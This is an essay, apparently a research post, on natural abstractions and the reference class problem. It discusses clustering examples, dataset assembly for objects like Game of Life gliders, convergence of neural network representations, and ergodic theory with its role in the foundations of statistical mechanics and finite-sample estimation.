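*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) considers a very strong standard of uniformity for those classes, under which no way of dividing a class would change the probability in question. Because this covers all possible divisions, nobody can find or even verify such a class with finite data. Mediation is much less demanding. Among the gears from mould B, the share with a burr on the right has to stay about the same however the clerk sorts them by their *left* halves, and her rough table is enough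 to check that. The paper also argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, though they can't solve it for an individual case. This is encouraging for abstractions, which have to work across a population and not for one particular gear, although somebody still has to choose the population.

### Counting dogs without the concept of a dog

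The foundry has already sorted its gears onto shelves, but nobody has sorted dogs this way. Wentworth and Lorell estimate the general properties of dogs from large random sets of dogs. They acknowledge that this looks circular, because which animals count as dogs depends on those properties. A reader objected in the comments that if a person needs the concept to collect the set, the definition probably leaves out part of what it was supposed to explain.

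Wentworth replies that two definitions can refer to each other without being empty. The equations x = 2y and y = x/2 allow any pair of numbers in which x is twice y, because the second only rewrites the first. The equations x = 2y and y = x − 3 also define each quantity in terms of the other, but their only solution is x = 6 and y = 3. Clustering algorithms solve a pair of equations of this useful sort. One calculates which cluster each object belongs to from the data and the clusters' parameters, such as their averages. The other calculates the parameters from the data and the memberships.

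Suppose six animals in a yard weigh 3, 4, 5, 11, 12 and 13 kg. We assume that there are two equally common kinds and that the weights within each kind follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 kg. We don't know the average weight of either kind, m₁ for the lighter and m₂ for the heavier, or which animals belong to which. Given the averages, an animal of weight x belongs to the heavier kind with probability

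1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = (m₂ − m₁)(x − (m₁ + m₂)/2)/4.

We then recalculate each kind's average as the mean of all six weights, counting each animal in proportion to its probability of belonging to that kind. We start from a bad guess, averages of 3 kg and 5 kg, and alternate between the two calculations.

| | Lighter kind, average (kg) | Heavier kind, average (kg) | Probability that the 5 kg animal is of the heavier kind |
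|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 3.00 | 5.00 | 62% |
| After one round | 4.13 | 9.36 | 9% |
| After two rounds | 3.98 | 11.70 | 0.4% |
| After three rounds | 4.00 | 11.99 | 0.3% |

At first the 5 kg animal seems more likely to belong with the heavy ones. But the three heaviest animals raise the second average, so the 5 kg animal fits it less well, and the average rises further. The process settles at averages of about 4 and 12 kg, with three animals in each kind. Nobody needs to know what a dog is to group the animals this way.

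Wentworth and Lorell find natural latents in both halves of the calculation. An animal's kind is a latent over its properties, since many of them reveal the kind and they should be roughly independent once the kind is known. The kind is an instance-level latent, like the mould of a gear. A kind's parameters are a latent over the animals of that kind, and they have a single value for the whole yard.

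The equations can have more than one solution. If we start with both averages at exactly 8 kg, every animal is equally likely to be of either kind and the averages never change. Wentworth accepts this, but expects the solutions to be fairly few and separate in practice, so agents who settle on different ones are still choosing among a small number of options.

His reply seems to me to answer the charge of circularity. It does less to settle the reference class, because the yard and the assumptions came from outside the procedure. If we had assumed a standard deviation of 5 kg, both averages would have drifted to 8 kg, and the procedure would have found only one kind of animal. If the yard had also held two elephants of 4,000 kg, the same procedure would have grouped the six smaller animals as one kind and the elephants as the other. We can estimate the spread from the data and compare different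 numbers of kinds, but only by adding some rule for preferring one description to another.

*Does clustering identify natural kinds?* recounts a similar argument among philosophers about machine learning. David Watson claimed that some clustering algorithms can identify some natural kinds, which are groupings that exist in nature independently of our interests. Tom Sterkenburg replied that no general guarantee supports this. Watson answered that he had meant to show that clustering, or something much like it, is essential to any effort to find such kinds. Sterkenburg is right that there is no general guarantee, and the yard supports Watson's more modest claim.

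Wentworth and Lorell also discuss minivans and pickup trucks, which form two clusters. Manufacturers could blur the clusters by building enough vehicles in between, but nobody can blur them just by classifying the existing vehicles differently. This is a good answer to someone who thinks that categories are arbitrary. But it doesn't settle whether lorries and bicycles belong in the data, and adding them would change the clusters without anyone building anything.

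### The choice of axes

We also chose to measure the animals' weight rather than some other property. Wentworth agrees that the two equations leave open which properties, or axes, to use. To choose them, he relies on robustness, the requirement that different properties give much the same clusters.

An example shows why this could work. Suppose that each of many properties indicates an animal's true kind 80 per cent of the time, with errors that are independent given the kind. Someone who goes by the majority of 25 such properties will misclassify fewer than one animal in 2,000. A second person who uses 25 other properties will be equally accurate, so the two will sort nearly all the animals in the same way. Here the properties are the parts, and the kind is a natural latent over them.

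It would fail if the second person happened to choose 25 measurements of coat colour, since she would then sort the animals by colour. Wentworth and Lorell guard against this by asking for a "typical wide variety" of axes. But "typical" only means something relative to a range of possible axes and some idea of how common each sort is. There are endlessly many ways to describe a dog, most of them useless, such as its distance from the nearest post office. So the reference class problem arises again, this time for properties. Another reader pointed out that people learning the word "dog" already have concepts such as animal, head and leg, and so know what to look at. That is surely how children learn the word, but it doesn't explain where the axes for the earliest concepts came from.

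Robustness does help with a different objection. Adragna noted in the same comments that every subset of a collection of dogs has its own latent. Three-legged grey dogs, for example, share three legs and grey fur as well as everything that all dogs share. Twenty dogs have more than a million subsets, so a learner needs some way to choose among the latents. One can't tell from a dog's bark or skull shape that it is grey and has lost a leg, so this grouping doesn't survive a change of axes. The grouping of poodles does, because one can identify the same animals by coat, skull or genome. The test therefore rules out most of the subsets but keeps several nested classes, such as poodles, dogs and mammals, and gives no reason to count over one instead of another.

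### Objects with no fixed parts

The clerk could compare gears because the left half of one corresponds to the left half of the next. Many things are harder to match part by part. Thane Ruthenis, an AI-risk researcher, discusses this problem in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2* (2025). Some animals have no eyes, others use echolocation, and even a single dog's number of cells changes.

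Ruthenis's main example comes from the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of live or dead cells that change according to the state of their neighbours. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Anyone watching can easily see it as an object, but there is no fixed set of cells for it to be an abstraction over. Suppose a glider travels 1,000 cells diagonally across an empty grid, which takes 4,000 steps. A three-by-three window fixed somewhere on its path will be empty for more than 3,950 of them. A window that moves with the glider will show the same four arrangements in turn, each for a quarter of the time. The two windows give very different frequencies for the same history, and only the moving one helps in learning what a glider is.

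Ruthenis calls the general task *dataset assembly* in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3*. It means choosing which variables to consider, which samples of them to use, and which functions of them to calculate, so that the results behave like repeated samples from one fixed structure. Physicists do this when they study a fluid by following a particle in the stream instead of watching a point in space. Suppose a river gets 0.1 degrees warmer with each kilometre downstream, its temperature never changes at any one place, and it flows at 5 km an hour. A thermometer fixed to a bridge records no change, while one on a drifting raft records a rise of half a degree an hour.

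The moving window has to follow the glider, which requires knowing what a glider looks like. Ruthenis acknowledges that we need stable samples to learn the abstractions, but can't pick out those samples until we know which abstractions we are looking for. The two have to be learned jointly, and Ruthenis offers no method yet, describing the post as little more than a stub.

The method that worked for the animals could perhaps be extended by treating the position of the window as a third unknown, alongside the memberships and the parameters. But a search over positions can create the pattern it finds. If we slide each of 1,000 rows of random numbers until its largest number is in the middle, then average the rows, the average will have a sharp peak in the middle, though the rows have nothing in common. The clerk's test of splitting the stock into two lots won't catch the mistake, since both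 lots will show the peak.

A better check is to choose how far to slide each row using only its odd-numbered places, then look for a peak in the even-numbered ones. A peak appears there if each row contains a real bump several places wide, but not if the numbers are random. This is the redundancy condition again, since it tests whether one part of the pattern carries information about another. The check won't find the glider for us, but it can show whether we have found a real pattern.

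Some transformation will turn anything into anything else, so a learner can't take them all equally seriously. Ruthenis instead proposes using a probability distribution over which structures are likely to occur together, weighted towards simple ones, and trying the likely transformations first. If we see a dog now, for instance, we should expect the same dog a moment later. A learner may well have to proceed this way, but the distribution doesn't come from counting, and counting was supposed to make such a distribution unnecessary.

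One reader suggested a more modest method of marking every cell that changed during 1,000 steps, which would show the glider's trail. This requires an interest in change but no concept of a glider. It mostly works for one glider in an empty grid, but a crowded grid would be much harder.

### Training data as a reference class

The people who assemble datasets for AI systems already have their own concepts, which affects how we should interpret some evidence for natural abstractions. Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, reported that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are coming to represent things in similar ways, and proposed that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

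A simpler explanation for the networks' agreement is that people chose what went into their training data. People photograph and write about things they find worth recording, including cars, so a network trained on pictures and a network trained on text will both learn about cars. Adding satellite images and medical scans would broaden the data, but people also designed the satellites and scanners and decided where to point them.

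*Abstractions are not Natural* argues more broadly that when two systems share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the systems themselves are similar. It describes a game in which two players see the same board of 36 black or white pixels. One scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the other for making the outer rim white and the middle black. The first will presumably come to think in terms of top and bottom, and the second in terms of rim and middle. This is plausible, but the board starts in a random state, so no pixel carries information about any other and the pixels have no natural latent worth learning. The example therefore shows that goals can supply categories where the environment has none, but not that they would override categories the environment does have.

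A defender of the hypothesis replied in the comments that the systems need to share an environment, but don't need the same senses or goals. People can't see radio waves or infrared, but they came to use both concepts as their abilities grew. The defender added that if capable systems with different goals failed to converge, that would count against the hypothesis. The reply is fair about senses and goals, but it still requires a shared environment, and a network's environment is its training data.

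Whether human selection can explain the agreement depends on how people select. If they select by kind, for example by taking many more gears from mould A than from mould B, the shares of the moulds change, but the halves of each gear still match, and gears from one mould are still independent in everything else. The mould remains a natural latent. Similarly, people photograph far more dogs than beetles. This can make a network more likely to learn the concept of a dog, but it can't create the correlations that make the concept useful, such as the one between dogs' ears and tails.

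Selecting objects by their parts is different because it can create false links between those parts. If someone keeps only the gears from mould B that have a burr on exactly one half, the clerk's table gives 1,225 of them. Among these, a burr on the left means no burr on the right, so the halves share one bit of information that did not come from the foundry. Photographs must contain many such links, because photographers choose poses, angles and backgrounds together. Two networks trained on the same pictures would learn the same false links and agree about them. Selection can also hide an abstraction completely, as it did for the clerk who counted only one mould.

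So agreement between networks trained on human data is weak evidence that an abstraction is natural. It would be stronger evidence if people had selected the networks' training data in very different ways. But if the sceptic counts all data collected with human instruments as selected by humans, no experiment that people could run would provide evidence against the sceptic's explanation.

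## When do averages over time or space equal averages over worlds?

Counting gears or dogs requires someone to decide which objects belong together. That decision is easier when the instances are successive moments of one isolated gas, because time orders them and the gas keeps the same parts throughout. Each probability would then be the fraction of time the gas spends in a given state or, for a large magnet, the fraction of locations where a given local arrangement occurs. Ergodic theory studies when these fractions converge as the time or region grows, and what values they converge to.

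### Birkhoff's theorem

Let T be the rule that takes each state x of a system to its state one time step later, and let μ be a probability measure that gives each set of states A a probability μ(A). The measure is stationary if the next state is in A with the same probability as the present one, for every A. The time average for A is the limit, as n grows, of

(1/n) × (the number of the n states x, Tx, T²x, …, Tⁿ⁻¹x that lie in A).

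George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that if μ is stationary, this limit exists for almost every x, meaning all x outside a set of μ-probability zero. If μ is also *ergodic*, the limit equals μ(A) for almost every x. A stationary measure is ergodic if every set of states that trajectories neither enter nor leave has probability 0 or 1.

For example, suppose a bag contains a fair coin and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, and someone draws one at random and tosses it for ever. This process is stationary, and every toss has a 70 per cent chance of heads. But the long-run share of heads in any one sequence will be 50 or 90 per cent, depending on the coin, because the measure is a mixture of two ergodic components and each sequence comes from only one of them.

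The theorem also covers combinations of events, which matter most for natural latents. For an ergodic measure, the share of moments when the system is in A and then in B ten steps later approaches the probability of that pair of events. If each moment's record takes one of finitely many values, there are only countably many finite patterns, so almost every history gives the right frequency for all of them at once. Almost any single infinite history is therefore enough to determine the whole joint distribution of the records.

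Averages over space use shifts in position instead of steps in time. An example is an infinite grid of magnets, as in the Ising model, with a measure that stays the same if the whole grid moves one place in any direction. Norbert Wiener extended Birkhoff's theorem to this setting. As a square window grows, the share of positions in it that show a given pattern approaches a limit for almost every grid. If the measure is ergodic under the shifts, that limit is the pattern's probability. The shape of the window matters. If a separate coin toss for each row decides whether all its magnets point up or down, a large square will contain about as many up as down, but a window that grows only along one row will contain only one direction.

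### Why the theorem holds

Here is the main idea of the proof for an ergodic measure. Let a be the highest level to which the running share of time in A keeps returning. Dropping the first step of a trajectory doesn't change a, so the states for which a exceeds any given number form a set that trajectories neither enter nor leave. Since the measure is ergodic, a is the same for almost every state. From almost every state, the system will at some point have spent a share of at least a − 0.01 of its steps in A (any small margin would do in place of 0.01). The same is true from the state it has then reached, so we can cut the trajectory into consecutive stretches that each have a share of at least a − 0.01. A long trajectory therefore has about that share too.

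Next we average over starting states, weighted by μ. Because μ is stationary, the system is in A with probability μ(A) at every step, so the average share is exactly μ(A). It follows that μ(A) is at least a − 0.01, and since the margin of 0.01 was arbitrary, μ(A) is at least a. The same reasoning shows that μ(A) is at most b, the lowest level to which the share keeps returning. But b can't be greater than a, so both equal μ(A), and the share converges to μ(A). A full proof also has to deal with the rare states whose first stretch is extremely long.

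### Mixing

Ergodicity doesn't make distant moments independent. Suppose a light alternates between on and off at every step, forever, and a fair coin decides which state comes first. This process is stationary and ergodic, and the light is on half the time however the coin lands. But anyone who sees the light once can work out its state a million steps later.

*Mixing* is the stronger condition that rules this out. A measure is mixing if the probability of being in A now and in B after n steps approaches μ(A)μ(B) as n grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ergodic Hierarchy* ranks ergodicity and mixing by how random the behaviour is. At the top are Bernoulli systems, which amount to independent repetitions of a chance event.

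If a process is mixing, coarse records from distant moments share almost no information, so they need no latent to explain what they share. Records of the light, however, share one bit no matter how far apart they are. The light's phase is a natural latent over these records. A clerk could find it in a single history by tabulating pairs of moments, because the phase is "on" at half of the starting moments and "off" at the other half.

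### Where a measure comes back in

Birkhoff's result holds for almost every starting state, and "almost every" is relative to a measure. The doubling map shows how much the choice of measure matters. It takes a number x from 0 up to but not including 1, doubles it, and subtracts 1 if the result is 1 or more. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and then 0.6 again. In binary, doubling moves the point one place to the right, so each step deletes the first digit after the point. The share of time that x spends in the upper half of the range is therefore the share of 1s among its binary digits.

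Under the uniform measure, the probability of an interval is its length. This measure is stationary because the numbers that land in any interval come from two intervals, each half as long. The binary digits then behave like tosses of a fair coin, and almost every number spends half its time in the upper half. But doubling takes 1/7 to 2/7, then to 4/7, then back to 1/7. Only 4/7 is in the upper half, so 1/7 spends one third of its time there. This is consistent with the theorem, because 1/7 belongs to a set of exceptions whose total length is zero.

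For any p between 0 and 1, there is a measure under which the digits are independent and each is a 1 with probability p. Deleting the first digit leaves a sequence with the same distribution, so this measure is stationary too. It is also mixing, and therefore ergodic. Under this measure, almost every number spends a share p of its time in the upper half. If p is 0.9, the numbers that spend 90% of their time there have a total length of zero, and the numbers that are typical under the uniform measure have probability zero under this one.

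Some numbers have no long-run share of 1s, such as those whose digits come in alternating blocks of 0s and 1s, each ten times as long as the last. Exceptions with total length zero can also be common in practice. For example, a computer that stores x to 53 binary places runs out of digits after 53 doublings, and the number stays at 0 from then on.

This is a serious gap for anyone who starts with a measure, since the theorem can't show that the actual history is typical. One can instead read the distribution off the world. If the share of every finite pattern of digits in the actual history settles to a limit, those limits define a stationary measure, and no measure has to be chosen beforehand. The history that starts at 1/7, for instance, gives a weight of one third to each of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. But a finite stretch of history doesn't guarantee that the shares will settle.

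The choice of measure also changes the natural latents. Under the uniform measure, distant runs of digits are independent, so they have no latent. The binary digits of 1/7 repeat 001 forever, so under the measure it gives, any two neighbouring digits determine the place in the cycle and therefore all the other digits. The place in the cycle is then an exact natural latent over distant runs of two or more digits, with an entropy of log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.58.

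### Can anything single out one measure?

One proposal is to allow only *absolutely continuous* measures, which give probability zero to every set whose length or volume is zero. For the doubling map, this leaves exactly one stationary measure, the uniform one. The requirement is weak because it only determines which sets to ignore, not how probable any interval is. It also doesn't depend on units or scale, since a smooth change of coordinates never gives volume to a set that had none.

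This proposal is too strict for systems with friction. A marble in a bowl always comes to rest at the bottom, so the only stationary measure puts all its weight on a single state, which has no volume. Mathematicians therefore look for *physical* measures, whose averages match the time averages from a set of starting states with positive volume. The best-known examples are the Sinai–Ruelle–Bowen (SRB) measures. The measure concentrated on the marble's resting state is physical because every starting state leads there. If the bowl has two hollows, there are two physical measures, and the marble's starting state determines which one matches its time averages.

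A third idea is to disturb the system slightly at every step and see which measure remains as the disturbance shrinks. If the system starts at 1/7, an error of a billionth doubles at each step and exceeds a tenth after 27 steps, so the orbit soon leaves its cycle. If the disturbance is a small random displacement that wraps around at 1, the uniform measure is the only one that remains stationary.

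But an equally small disturbance can give a different answer. Suppose that after each step we redraw every binary digit from the thirtieth onwards, making each one a 1 with probability 0.9. This moves the number by less than two billionths. Yet the redrawn digits eventually reach the front, so in the long run the number spends nine tenths of its time in the upper half. The same happens if we redraw only from the thousandth digit onwards. Stability under noise picks out the uniform measure only if the noise is spread smoothly over lengths. So all three criteria use length or volume to define what is typical. In mechanics there is a good reason to use volume, because Joseph Liouville's theorem shows that the motion of an isolated system preserves volume in the space of positions and momenta. Volume is therefore a stationary measure, but it is not the only one.

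### The dispute over gases

*A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) raises our question about Gibbs's ensembles, asking what an imagined collection of gases can tell us about a single real gas. Boltzmann introduced the ergodic hypothesis in 1871. Lebowitz and Penrose (1973) give Maxwell's version, in which a system left to itself will sooner or later pass through every state that has its energy. All gases with the same energy would then follow a single path, so their long-run averages would agree. But Artur Rosenthal and Michel Plancherel proved in 1913 that the hypothesis is false whenever the states with a given energy form a surface of more than one dimension, because the path is a curve and cannot fill such a surface.

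Ergodicity in Birkhoff's sense doesn't require a system to visit every state, so it could replace the assumption that a system does. The *microcanonical* measure spreads probability evenly by volume over the states with a given energy. On the standard account, a measurement lasts so long compared with molecular collisions that an instrument effectively records an infinite time average. By Birkhoff's theorem, this average equals the microcanonical average if the gas is ergodic.

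van Lith (2001), in *Ergodic Theory, Interpretations of Probability and the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics*, set out several objections. If instruments recorded infinite time averages, nobody would ever see a gas change, since successive measurements would give the same result. An average over a finite time may also be far from the infinite one. And the exceptional starting states have probability zero only under the microcanonical measure, which is what the account was supposed to justify.

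David Malament and Sandy Zabell found a way around the first two objections in 1980. As van Lith explains, they took a measurement to give a quantity's value at that moment, so that part of their account no longer used time averages. They then argued that the microcanonical measure gives the actual probabilities because, for an ergodic system, it is the only measure that is both stationary and absolutely continuous.

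To see why μ is unique, let ν be another such measure. The states whose time average for A differs from μ(A) have zero volume, so ν gives them probability zero. Because ν is stationary, ν(A) equals the average under ν of the time averages for A, and that average is μ(A).

Malament and Zabell also replaced absolute continuity with an equivalent condition that they thought easier to defend, *translation continuity*. It requires the probability of a set of states to change very little when the set is shifted very slightly. The measure on the doubling map with p = 0.9 fails this condition. It gives probability 1 to the set of numbers with nine tenths of their digits equal to 1, but shifting the set by almost any distance, however small, reduces its probability to 0. Since we can't prepare or measure a gas with perfect precision, it is reasonable to rule out probabilities that behave like this.

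This defence works for an observer's probabilities, but not for probabilities read off an actual history. Over any finite time, the states of one gas lie along a curve with no volume. The distribution of time along this curve is not translation continuous, because shifting the curve slightly usually leaves almost no overlap with the original. To get a continuous measure, we have to blur the history, just as the clerk had to round the widths of the gears' teeth.

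Leeds (1989), in *Discussion: Malament and Zabell on Gibbs Phase Averaging*, argued that Malament and Zabell's explanation begged questions about how equilibrium in a gas relates to equilibrium in a probability distribution. According to van Lith, his point is that a distribution that is stationary now must always have been the same, since the laws of motion can't turn a changing distribution into a fixed one. Yet gases do reach equilibrium from other states. To address this, van Lith requires only that the averages of a chosen set of quantities stay within small bounds for a certain period.

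Probabilities defined as shares of time are stationary by definition, so they can't describe a gas that is still spreading out. Van Lith considers them untenable as an interpretation of probability for this reason. We could avoid the problem by counting only over a period when the gas has settled, but then we need to decide which period belongs in the reference class.

Van Lith also discusses the philosopher Jan von Plato, who defended time averages as probabilities for ergodic systems. Richard von Mises, who founded the frequency theory of probability, had refused to apply it to the successive states of one system because they are not random in the sense he required. Ergodicity makes the states representative in the long run, but only Bernoulli systems provide independent repetitions. Ergodicity is enough for natural latents, because they need correct frequencies for combinations but not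 independent repetitions.

John Earman and Miklós Rédei argued in 1996 that most of the systems physicists study are not ergodic, although statistical methods work for many of them. Any explanation that covers the non-ergodic systems will presumably cover the ergodic ones too, so they concluded that ergodicity is unnecessary. Peter Vranas replied in 1998 with *epsilon-ergodicity*, which allows a system to be non-ergodic on a small set of states. Frigg and Werndl (2011), in *Explaining Thermodynamic-Like Behaviour In Terms of Epsilon-Ergodicity*, define a system as epsilon-ergodic if it is ergodic on a set of states of measure 1 − ε that trajectories never leave, where ε is tiny or zero. They argue that good mathematical and numerical evidence shows that real gases meet this condition. The best-known theorem cited against this view is that regular motion survives a very small disturbance.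 Frigg and Werndl reply that the disturbances in a gas are too large for the theorem to apply.

A more recent reply does not assume ergodicity. In a gas, the states that look like equilibrium occupy almost the whole energy surface. *Rethinking Boltzmannian Equilibrium* (2015) traces this characterisation of equilibrium to Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest in 1912. Suppose the remaining states have measure δ. Since the measure is stationary, the share of time spent in them, averaged over all starting states, is δ. So at most a fraction √δ of starting states lead to histories that spend more than √δ of their time there. If δ is a millionth, at least 99.9 per cent of starting states lead to histories that are in equilibrium at least 99.9 per cent of the time.

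*Essentially Ergodic Behaviour* (2020) concludes that stationarity and one dominant region are enough for nearly all trajectories to spend most of their time in that region. *The Ergodic Hypothesis* (2023) argues that such systems behave as if they were ergodic. This looks like the general explanation that Earman and Rédei expected, since it covers both ergodic and non-ergodic systems.

But people don't prepare gases at random. If a gas of 10²² molecules starts in the left half of a box, its starting state belongs to a region that makes up about 2^(−10²²) of the total. All of that region could lie among the 0.1 per cent of exceptions. Frigg and Werndl face a similar problem, because their calculation assumes that ε is very small even compared with the measure of the starting region, which is a very strong assumption for this gas. They note that a weaker assumption would be enough, namely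 that the exceptional states make up only a small part of the starting region. But this is an assumption about the particular motion, and it can't follow from the size of ε.

How the molecules interact also matters. Frigg and Werndl point out that a collection of harmonic oscillators, such as weights bouncing on separate springs, doesn't settle into equilibrium as a gas does. They think this shows a weakness in explanations based on *typicality*, the idea that equilibrium needs no further explanation because nearly all states are equilibrium states. *Reconceptualising equilibrium in Boltzmannian statistical mechanics and characterising its existence* (2015) makes the same criticism.

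### Khinchin and the age of the universe

Frigg and Werndl stress that ergodicity has no implications for how quickly a system approaches equilibrium. Even an ergodic gas can also take a very long time to go through its possible arrangements. Suppose we record only whether each of 100 molecules is in the left or right half of a box. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible arrangements. If the molecules took up a new one a billion times a second without repeating any, they would need 40 trillion years to go through them all, about 3,000 times the age of the universe. A litre of air has vastly more arrangements than that, so we can learn essentially nothing from its history so far about how often most of them occur.

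Most of the quantities physicists measure are sums over molecules. In the 1940s, the mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin showed that such sums have nearly the same value almost everywhere on the energy surface, so their average along a short path will be close to their average over the whole surface. Malament and Zabell used his theorem and later ones like it to explain why measured values cluster closely around the microcanonical average.

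For example, if N = 10²² molecules move independently and each is equally likely to be in either half of a container, the fraction in the left half has a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 1/(2√N), or 5 × 10⁻¹². Averaging the fraction over time, whether for a second or a century, can't increase its spread across starting states. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far from its mean, at most one starting state in 40,000 has a time average that differs from 1/2 by more than a billionth, and the true proportion is far smaller. This result requires stationarity and a very large number of molecules, but not ergodicity.

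The same reasoning helps with the correlations that matter for mediation. We can divide a litre of gas into a million cubic millimetres, record whether each holds more molecules than average, and measure how often two cubes a centimetre apart are both above average. This frequency is an average over nearly a million pairs, so it should be within about a thousandth of its expected value. This lets us check, inside one gas at one moment, that distant regions are close to independent at a given temperature and density, though only for coarse records like these.

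Khinchin's argument depends on the parts influencing each other only weakly or over short distances. In the Ising model with strong coupling, most spins point the same way, and that direction is as likely to be up as down. The magnetisation averaged over all states is therefore zero, which is far from its value in nearly every individual state. *When do Gibbsian phase averages and Boltzmannian equilibrium values agree?* (2020) shows that the conditions for agreement between the two can fail in this model and in the six-vertex model. Khinchin's argument also assumes a measure. "Nearly all states" means nearly all by volume, so someone with no reason to trust volume has no reason to expect the fraction to be close to 1/2.

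### What ergodicity can say about abstraction

One critic of Wentworth's mathematics, who shares his hopes for the project, used an isolated gas as an example. After enough time, someone who knows the gas's initial state imprecisely can predict a given molecule's velocity only from the average energy. More knowledge or computing power does not improve the prediction until they have enough of both to simulate the gas exactly. The critic suggested that one could probably prove a theorem to this effect, for instance that the motion is ergodic within regions of constant energy. Energy would then be an abstraction that even a far more intelligent observer had to use.

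Ergodicity does support part of this, because it implies that every conserved quantity is a function of the energy, apart from a negligible set of exceptions. A conserved quantity here is one that we calculate from the state in the same way at every moment and that never changes. If it had two different values among states of the same energy, each with positive probability, the states with one of those values would form a set that trajectories never enter or leave, and ergodicity excludes such sets. For latents calculated in the same way at every moment, this is the kind of uniqueness sought in the theory of natural latents. But an isolated gas has a single energy throughout its history, so the fractions of time it spends in different states can't supply the spread over energies that makes energy informative.

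Ergodicity isn't enough for mediation, as the alternating light showed. Distant moments must also be independent given the energy, which requires mixing within each region of constant energy. Even mixing helps only with coarse records, because the laws of motion are deterministic and reversible, so the exact state of an isolated gas at one moment determines its exact state at every other. If the records were exact, the full list of positions and velocities would be a natural latent over the moments, as the serial number was for the finely measured gears. Energy takes its place only if we first fix the precision of the records and then let enough time pass between moments.

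So someone still has to choose the records. Shalizi and Moore (2003), in *What Is a Macrostate?*, propose a way to improve on a first choice. They begin with whatever an observer can measure and treat two past records as equivalent if they give the same probabilities for future ones. The resulting classes, called *causal states*, are the coarsest description of the past that keeps all its information about the future. If the original measurements don't predict their own future as well as possible, the observer has to add something, such as a memory of earlier values or a new variable. The classes depend on both the system's dynamics and what the observer chose to measure. The method needs probabilities that are conditional frequencies in a sequence of records, so a long enough history of an ergodic system could supply them.

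A causal state always mediates between past and future, but it may not be redundant. Suppose a lamp is on or off, and at each step has a one in ten chance of switching. The causal state is whether the lamp is on now, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The future provides only 0.53 bits of information about it, leaving a redundancy error of 0.47 bits, as in the telephone example. In Shalizi and Moore's terms, the lamp has a statistical complexity of 1 bit and a predictive information of 0.53 bits. For any stationary process, the difference between the two is the uncertainty about the causal state that remains given only the future. The causal state is an exact natural latent between past and future when that difference is zero.

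## How much of the distribution can a single sample reveal?

If the world's statistics are uniform and ergodic, averages over an infinite region or history equal probabilities. But people can observe only finite samples. How much they can learn from a finite region depends on how far its correlations reach and how many different combinations its parts can form.

### Effective sample size

Consider a square grid of magnets, 1,000 on a side. Each magnet counts as +1 if it points up and −1 if it points down, and the two directions are equally likely. If the magnets were independent, the average over all million of them would typically be within about 0.001 of its expected value of zero. But neighbouring magnets tend to agree, so each one partly repeats what those around it have already shown. For n sites in a region much wider than the reach of the correlations,

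Var(average) ≈ (σ²/n) × Σ ρ(r),

where σ² is the variance at one site and ρ(r) is the correlation between two sites separated by the displacement r. The sum runs over all displacements, including r = 0, where the correlation is 1. The formula works because the variance of a sum is the total of all the covariances, and nearly every site contributes the same amount to that total.

The *correlation length* ξ is the distance over which the correlation falls by a factor of about 2.7. Suppose ρ(r) = e^(−|r|/ξ) with ξ = 10 sites. On a plane the sum is then about 2πξ², or 628, so the typical error is 0.025 instead of 0.001. Dividing the million magnets by 628 gives an *effective sample size* of about 1,600. The grid behaves like 1,600 independent blocks, each 25 magnets wide. If the correlation length were 300, the effective sample size would be only about four.

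Widening the grid adds blocks, so the error keeps falling, but it can fall very slowly. In a two-dimensional Ising model on the verge of settling on a common direction, the correlation between two magnets falls only as the inverse fourth root of the distance between them, and the sum in the formula grows without limit as the grid widens. Making the grid 1,000 times wider, with a million times as many magnets, then reduces the error only by a factor of 2.4. Loomis and Crutchfield (2023) point out in *Topology, convergence, and reconstruction of predictive states* that averages converge at different speeds in different processes, and that ergodicity alone implies no general rate.

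### The limit on block length

An average is a single number, but mediation and redundancy are claims about the joint distribution of whole parts. We can estimate a joint distribution from a long sequence of symbols by sliding a window of k symbols along it and counting how often each block appears. For any fixed k, the block frequencies of an ergodic process converge to the right probabilities as the sequence grows, but in a sequence of fixed length the estimates are only reliable if k is not very large.

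The limit depends on the *entropy rate* h, the average uncertainty about the next symbol given all the earlier ones. When k is large, nearly all the probability belongs to about 2^(hk) typical blocks of length k, which are roughly equally likely. A sequence of n symbols has about n windows, so it can't contain all the typical blocks unless n is at least about 2^(hk), which limits k to about (log₂ n)/h.

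Counting works up to nearly that length for many processes. Marton and Shields (1994) proved in *Entropy and the Consistent Estimation of Joint Distributions* that if k is at most (log n)/(h + ε), for any fixed ε above zero, the total difference between the counted and true probabilities of all blocks shrinks to zero. Their proof covers *weak Bernoulli* processes, which include independent draws and Markov chains that don't cycle. Donald Ornstein, Benjamin Weiss and Paul Shields had earlier obtained results for wider classes of process using a looser measure of closeness, which treats two blocks as nearly the same if they differ in only a few places. That measure uses information about which blocks resemble each other, which the clerk's fine table of gears lacked.

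For a million tosses of a fair coin, the limit is about 20 tosses:

| Block length | Possible blocks | What a million tosses show |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | Each block about 1,000 times, so most counts are within a few per cent |
| 20 | About a million | Each block about once on average, and 39 per cent of them never |
| 30 | About a billion | Almost every window differs from all the others |

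At 30 tosses, the table has the same fault as the clerk's table, in which every gear was unique and the serial number became a natural latent. English text carries roughly one bit per letter, so a novel of a million letters gives usable frequencies only for strings shorter than about 20 letters, or four words. More data helps little, because at one bit per symbol we have to double the sequence's length to extend those strings by one symbol. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe supplied one bit, the limit would be about 266 symbols.

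The same argument applies to patches of a grid. At one bit per magnet, a million magnets give reliable frequencies for patches of about 20 magnets, such as four by five. Natural latents over distant regions need much larger parts. Suppose each part is a 25-by-25 square of 625 magnets, and correlations reduce the entropy to 0.2 bits per magnet. Two distant squares then have about 250 bits of entropy between them, so counting their joint states would require around 10⁷⁵ positions for the pair.

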